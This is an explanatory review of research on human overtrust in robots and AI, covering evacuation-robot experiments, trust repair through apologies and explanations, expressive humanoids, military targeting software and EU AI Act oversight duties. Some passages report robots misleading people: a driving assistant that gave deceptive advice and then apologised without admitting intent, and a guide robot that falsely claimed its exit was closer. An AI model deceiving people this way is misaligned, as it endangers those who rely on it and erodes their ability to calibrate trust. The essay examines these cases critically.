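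Researchers can survey people before anything has gone wrong. In *A Case Study in Caregiver Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard asked parents of children with movement disabilities about robotic exoskeletons, which support a child's joints and balance. They chose exoskeletons because these seemed the most likely of all healthcare robots to reach people's homes. The full survey appeared in 2018.

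Borenstein and colleagues conclude that overtrust "appears to be likely" and that parents and children may use the exoskeleton in ways that put the child at greater risk. They define overtrust to include accepting too much risk because one expects the robot to reduce it. An exoskeleton could easily have this effect, since a parent who would never let an unsteady child climb a wall might allow it once the child is wearing one.

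The survey records what parents expected but not what they did. A parent who expects a child to try something risky may watch the child more closely. To detect overtrust, researchers would need to observe families using a device with a known rate of falls and ask the parents to estimate that rate.

### Limits of incident records

Incident records rarely include the occasions on which relying on a machine was right. Suppose people follow a system's advice 10,000 times and 100 of those decisions cause harm. Following the advice was the better policy if their own judgement would have caused harm 300 times, but the worse one if it would have caused harm only 20 times. A list of the 100 incidents is not enough to tell which is true.

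Usage totals do not fill this gap. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, but that figure does not show how often staff checked Maven's output, how often they rejected it or how many of their decisions were sound. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, but the published counts do not account for the distance driven with the systems on. Manufacturers whose cars transmit crash data automatically also learn of more crashes than manufacturers that rely on customer complaints, so a higher count may partly reflect better reporting.

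Records also tend to omit harm caused by ignoring a machine that was right. If a driver switches off a useful system and then crashes, the crash may never enter a database about automation. Someone who read only such databases would see many cases of misuse and almost none of disuse.

People judge what caused a failure when they already know the outcome. *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an April entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, stated that Maven had directly contributed to a lethal strike. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the Pentagon had published no findings. A month earlier, Albergotti's sources had confidently blamed humans, also without a published inquiry. Once people know that the building was a school, the outdated record looks like an obvious warning, but before the strike it may have looked as sound as thousands of others. An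 organisation could make later judgements more reliable by logging every recommendation, what the reviewer checked and what they decided, including the many cases in which nothing went wrong.

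## Experiments on preventing overtrust

A remedy for overtrust should make people less willing to follow a robot that is likely to fail, without making them less willing to follow one that works. Testing this requires a reliable robot and an unreliable one, to see whether the remedy widens the gap between how readily people follow each. Few experiments make this comparison. Most try a message or a way of behaving on a single robot and report whether trust rose or fell. Several remedies that raised trust in these experiments would make overtrust worse if the robot were still faulty.

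### Warnings about a robot's limits

Telling people that a robot can fail has had little visible effect. In the simulated drone strikes, people usually deferred to a robot that had said it could be wrong, and in the staged fire, some people followed a robot that a researcher had just said was broken. The drone experiment had no comparison group that didn't get the warning, so the warning may have helped a little.

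A general warning also leaves out when the robot is likely to fail. Suppose a guidance robot finds the exit 98% of the time in clear corridors and 50% of the time in smoke, and one emergency in six involves smoke. Its overall success rate is then 90%. Someone who knows only that figure will trust the robot slightly too little in clear corridors and far too much in smoke.

In a 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard recommend giving people more specific information. They say people should have a chance to learn how a robot can fail, and the robot should alert them when it cannot handle a situation. A car might warn its driver that it is uncertain about a left turn ahead and suggest switching off the autopilot. They also want some robots to detect whether a user is distracted or is a child. They report no test of these ideas in the column. An alert works only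 if the system can detect its own uncertainty, so a robot whose map wrongly shows an exit will give no alert.

### Apologies and promises after a mistake

Trust repair is an apology, promise or explanation meant to restore trust after a failure. *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 46 studies by Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, dates the idea in robotics to 2015. That year, *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, reported that the same words could restore trust or fail to, depending on when the robot used them.

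In one experiment, participants recruited online followed a virtual robot to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or took a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Some of the robots that had taken the detour displayed a message in a speech bubble, either on reaching the meeting room or during the alarm.

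| What the robot displayed | When | People who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after a direct route | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Nothing, after a detour | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| An empty speech bubble | During the alarm | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| A promise to be a better guide next time | On arrival | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An apology for taking so long | On arrival | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| A promise to be a better guide this time | During the alarm | 26 of 33 (79%) |
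| An apology for taking so long | During the alarm | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| "This exit is closer" | During the alarm | 30 of 41 (73%) |

(The article's text gives percentages only for the first two rows. The other counts are the ones that fit its group sizes, significance tests and total of 170 followers.)

Messages shown on arrival did no better than an empty bubble shown during the alarm. Messages shown during the alarm brought the robot roughly back to the level of one that had made no mistake, although the late apology's advantage over the empty bubble could be due to chance. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" is more concrete than one about "next time", which may never come.

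People may also have overlooked the early messages. The researchers excluded everyone who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, which removed far more people from some groups than from others. If the 480 recruits were split about equally among the eight groups, more than half of those who saw the early promise were excluded, compared with very few in the two groups without a message. The researchers argue that forgetting cannot explain the result, because the remaining participants remembered what the robot had displayed. That is true of those participants, but a message that so many people miss would be of little use in a real building.

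The late messages made people worse at telling the two robots apart. Without a message, the share of people who followed the robot was 47 percentage points higher for the direct robot than for the one that took a detour. The late promise removed this gap, although the robot had not shown any improvement. The claim about the closer exit was also false. Following the robot harmed nobody because the exit existed, but a robot with a broken map could have displayed the same message.

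A message improves calibration only if it depends on the robot's condition. Suppose half of the robots that take a detour have since corrected the fault and will find the exit 90% of the time, while the other half will find it 30% of the time. Someone who cannot tell them apart should expect success 60% of the time, even if every robot promises to do better. If the software allows the promise only after the robot has passed a reliable navigation test, people should raise their estimate to 90% when they see the promise and lower it to 30% when they don't.

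Trust repair can reward dishonesty. Ayoub and colleagues describe a simulated drive in which a robotic assistant gave deceptive advice and then apologised. The apology that best limited the damage to trust did not admit that the deception was intentional. Drivers who trusted the assistant after this apology did so partly because they did not know it had deceived them on purpose.

Experience can correct such trust later. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people lost more trust in a robot that promised to improve and then failed again than in one that had not responded to its failure. In an office, this experience would teach people to discount the robot's promises, but an evacuee may act on a promise only once and would learn this too late.

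### Explanations

Explanations seem more promising than apologies because people can assess a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reused the virtual emergency in which a crowd runs one way and a robot that has made a detour leads the other way. About 60 people saw each message.

| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
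|---|---|
| None (from the earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

With the last message, almost as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd. The abstract also says that explanations increase following even when they are uninformative, but the results give little support for this. The uninformative explanation, in which the robot mentioned that it was a robot, raised following by only three points over the plain request, and neither message did significantly better than saying nothing.

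The relevant reason persuaded people, but they had no way to check it, and it credited the robot's exit with an advantage it did not have, since both exits were equally far away. No group heard the same reason from a robot that led them to a dead end, so the experiment shows that a reason raised trust but does not show that it helped anyone judge the robot. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations may make people trust robots too much, and that empty or incorrect explanations may also influence people.

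A longer explanation didn't help. In a second experiment with 116 people, a message of several sentences about the emergency, the exits and the robot's camera persuaded 39%, against 42% for a single sentence. It also added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. (The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the 0.004 in the article, so the delay is less certain than it appears.)

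The researchers had planned to repeat the work with physical robots in 2020, but the pandemic prevented this. In the physical evacuations that Nayyar and colleagues reported in 2023, about 95% of people followed the robot anyway. If that is typical, a persuasive message can add little. A message that makes people stop following a robot that has gone wrong would be more useful, but none of these experiments tested one.

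An explanation is easier to defend when the robot has done nothing wrong. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a player's call for help because it was evacuating someone else, out of the player's sight. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Either way, it came to help 30 seconds later.

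| Trust in the robot (1–10) | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the immediate drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. This probably improved calibration, because the refusal was justified and players who knew the reason had no cause to think worse of the robot. However, a robot that invented an evacuation might have recovered just as much trust, since players could not verify the explanation.

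The longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game offers much weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues treat only the first drop as significant, but the two are almost the same size. The game also forced players to use the robot for some fires, so it could not show whether the explanation changed how much they relied on the robot.

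Explaining a robot's behaviour can make people less watchful before they have seen it work. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave people a task of their own while they supervised a robot. In the first trials, those who had received an explanation were more likely to concentrate on their own task, at the risk of neglecting the robot. The difference faded as participants watched more trials. The explanation saves effort if the robot works as described, but otherwise the supervisor may be looking elsewhere when it first fails. Participants' survey answers did not reveal the change in attention, so studies that rely on questionnaires, as Webb and colleagues did, may miss such effects.

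### Expressive and humanlike robots

A robot can also apologise with its face and voice. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, asked 30 students to work with a four-legged robot that had a dog-like face on a screen. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task it succeeded once and looked happy. Then it failed, looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance.

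In the delivery task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. The robot therefore regained 8.6 of the 19.5 points it had lost, or 44%. In the counting task, it regained 38% of the lost trust. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without it.

Most of the recovery was in how friendly and communicative people found the robot. In the delivery task, these ratings returned to the high 70s, while ratings of competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Even that smaller rise was unwarranted, because an apology is not evidence that the robot will get the next delivery right. People's willingness to use the robot again depended more on its record. After one failure, 90% would have given it another similar task, but after two failures and two apologies,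 only 63% would.

Some participants said that on a building site they would prefer a robot to correct or explain its mistake rather than express regret. Naderi and colleagues suggest that a robot reporting a count should show a photograph and a confidence score. Unlike a sad face, a photograph would let a worker check the count, so it could raise trust in a correct answer and lower trust in a wrong one. The researchers did not test this.

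Expressive behaviour does not protect a robot from the consequences of obvious mistakes. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics*, reports an experiment in which 50 men talked face to face with the humanoid robot Pepper. For half of them it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for the other half it spoke the same lines without moving. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, a hidden operator ran two conversations without errors, then a third in which the robot interrupted, wandered off the subject and gave illogical reasons. In each conversation, participants chose an item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings, and the robot argued for different choices.

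Once the mistakes began, the robot's influence on these choices fell by more than half, and reported trust fell for both versions. Those changes were in the right direction, since the advice had become worse. In the staged fire, by contrast, an earlier failure made no visible difference. Here the mistakes occurred in the same kind of conversation as the advice and were hard to miss. They always came last in a session of about two and a half hours, so tiredness may have added to the drop.

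Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it fell faster and further. In IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the researchers write that errors damaged trust and influence "whether or not the robot was expressive", and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. When the expressive robot made mistakes, brain regions involved in judging other people's intentions became more active. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, were highest in the men who trusted the robot least.

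According to the abstract, expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", but a more cautious account seems safer. Much of the support comes from links between brain activity, hormones and trust in two groups of about 25 men. Further analyses, including one that varied the order of the sessions, gave the pattern only slight support.

These results are only weak evidence against the advice of Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, who recommend that designers, at least in some cases, avoid features that encourage people to see a robot as human, because a false sense of familiarity can hide the risk. The expressive Pepper lost people's trust once its reasoning stopped making sense. But the three researchers' concern is mainly about what people expect of a robot before they have seen it fail, and the expressive robot did engage people more while it was working well. People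 might not have noticed an error that sounded sensible. The tasks also involved no danger and were mostly matters of taste, so the experiment measured influence rather than overtrust.

Aroyo and colleagues object to the advice for another reason, calling it too simplistic. Some people overtrust a robot because they think machines are objective and do not make mistakes. A humanlike robot might remind them that it can err like a person. Both arguments are plausible, and which effect is stronger may depend on the task. An experiment could settle this for a given task by having a humanlike robot and a plain one each give good and bad advice, then comparing how well people tell the good advice from the bad.

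### Procedures around the robot

An organisation could also have people record their own judgement before they hear a robot's advice. Participants in the simulated drone strikes did this and usually deferred to the robot anyway when it disagreed, so the step is not enough to prevent deference. It may still reduce deference, but the simulations did not test this because no group heard the robot's opinion first.

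A recorded answer is more useful if a disagreement with the robot triggers another check. In the laboratory version, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when the robot disagreed. Suppose a second person, also right 72% of the time and making independent errors, had settled each disagreement without knowing who had given which answer. The final answers would have been right 72% of the time, however often the robot was wrong. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, this rule would have been slightly less accurate than accepting the robot's answer, which would have been right in 78% of disagreements. None of the experiments on robot advice described here tested such a rule.

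Repeated errors could trigger a check too. Naderi and colleagues propose that after two failures a robot should show evidence for its results or ask a person to confirm them before it continues. They base the two-failure limit on the drop in people's willingness to use the robot again, but they did not test whether the rule would prevent errors.

People at a locked door could guard against overtrust by checking that a robot has permission to enter. Hardly anyone in the dormitory experiment did this unprompted. A building could give genuine delivery robots a digital pass that opens the door, and tell residents never to open it for a robot themselves. A pass is harder for an impostor to copy than a logo or a box of cookies, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over a genuine robot. Tighter access control seems to have kept out more human intruders at airports, but nobody appears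 to have tested an authorisation check with robots.

Drills are also untested as a remedy. A drill in which the robot always finds the exit could increase overtrust, as the cat-feeding robot's good record seems to have done. It would be better to include one in which the robot leads people the wrong way and they have to leave it. The mistake should probably happen during the alarm, because people in the staged fire gave little weight to one they had seen beforehand. Researchers could then test whether people who had done this drill were quicker to abandon a faulty robot months later and still followed a working one.

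### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by use and by product. Providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their capacities and limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

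These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the article will cover only part of the problem. It protects decisions through a designated overseer, a role that an evacuee in a corridor or a resident at a door does not have. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to targeting software such as Maven. Where the Act does apply, the experiments with warnings give little reason to expect that awareness alone will help much. The power to override a system helps only if overseers have the time and information to recognise a bad recommendation.

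Liability could discourage companies from exaggerating what their robots can do. Aroyo and colleagues explain that under EU product law a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that advertises a robot as safe and trustworthy raises those expectations, and so increases its own risk of having to pay for an accident.

Users may be unable to comply with rules that put the burden on them. Belgian traffic law, for example, requires drivers to be able to take control at all times, but Aroyo and colleagues cite cognitive research showing that people cannot realistically do so within a few seconds of a warning. They raise the possibility of special training and a licence for passengers of autonomous vehicles, and call for research on whether liability makes people more careful.
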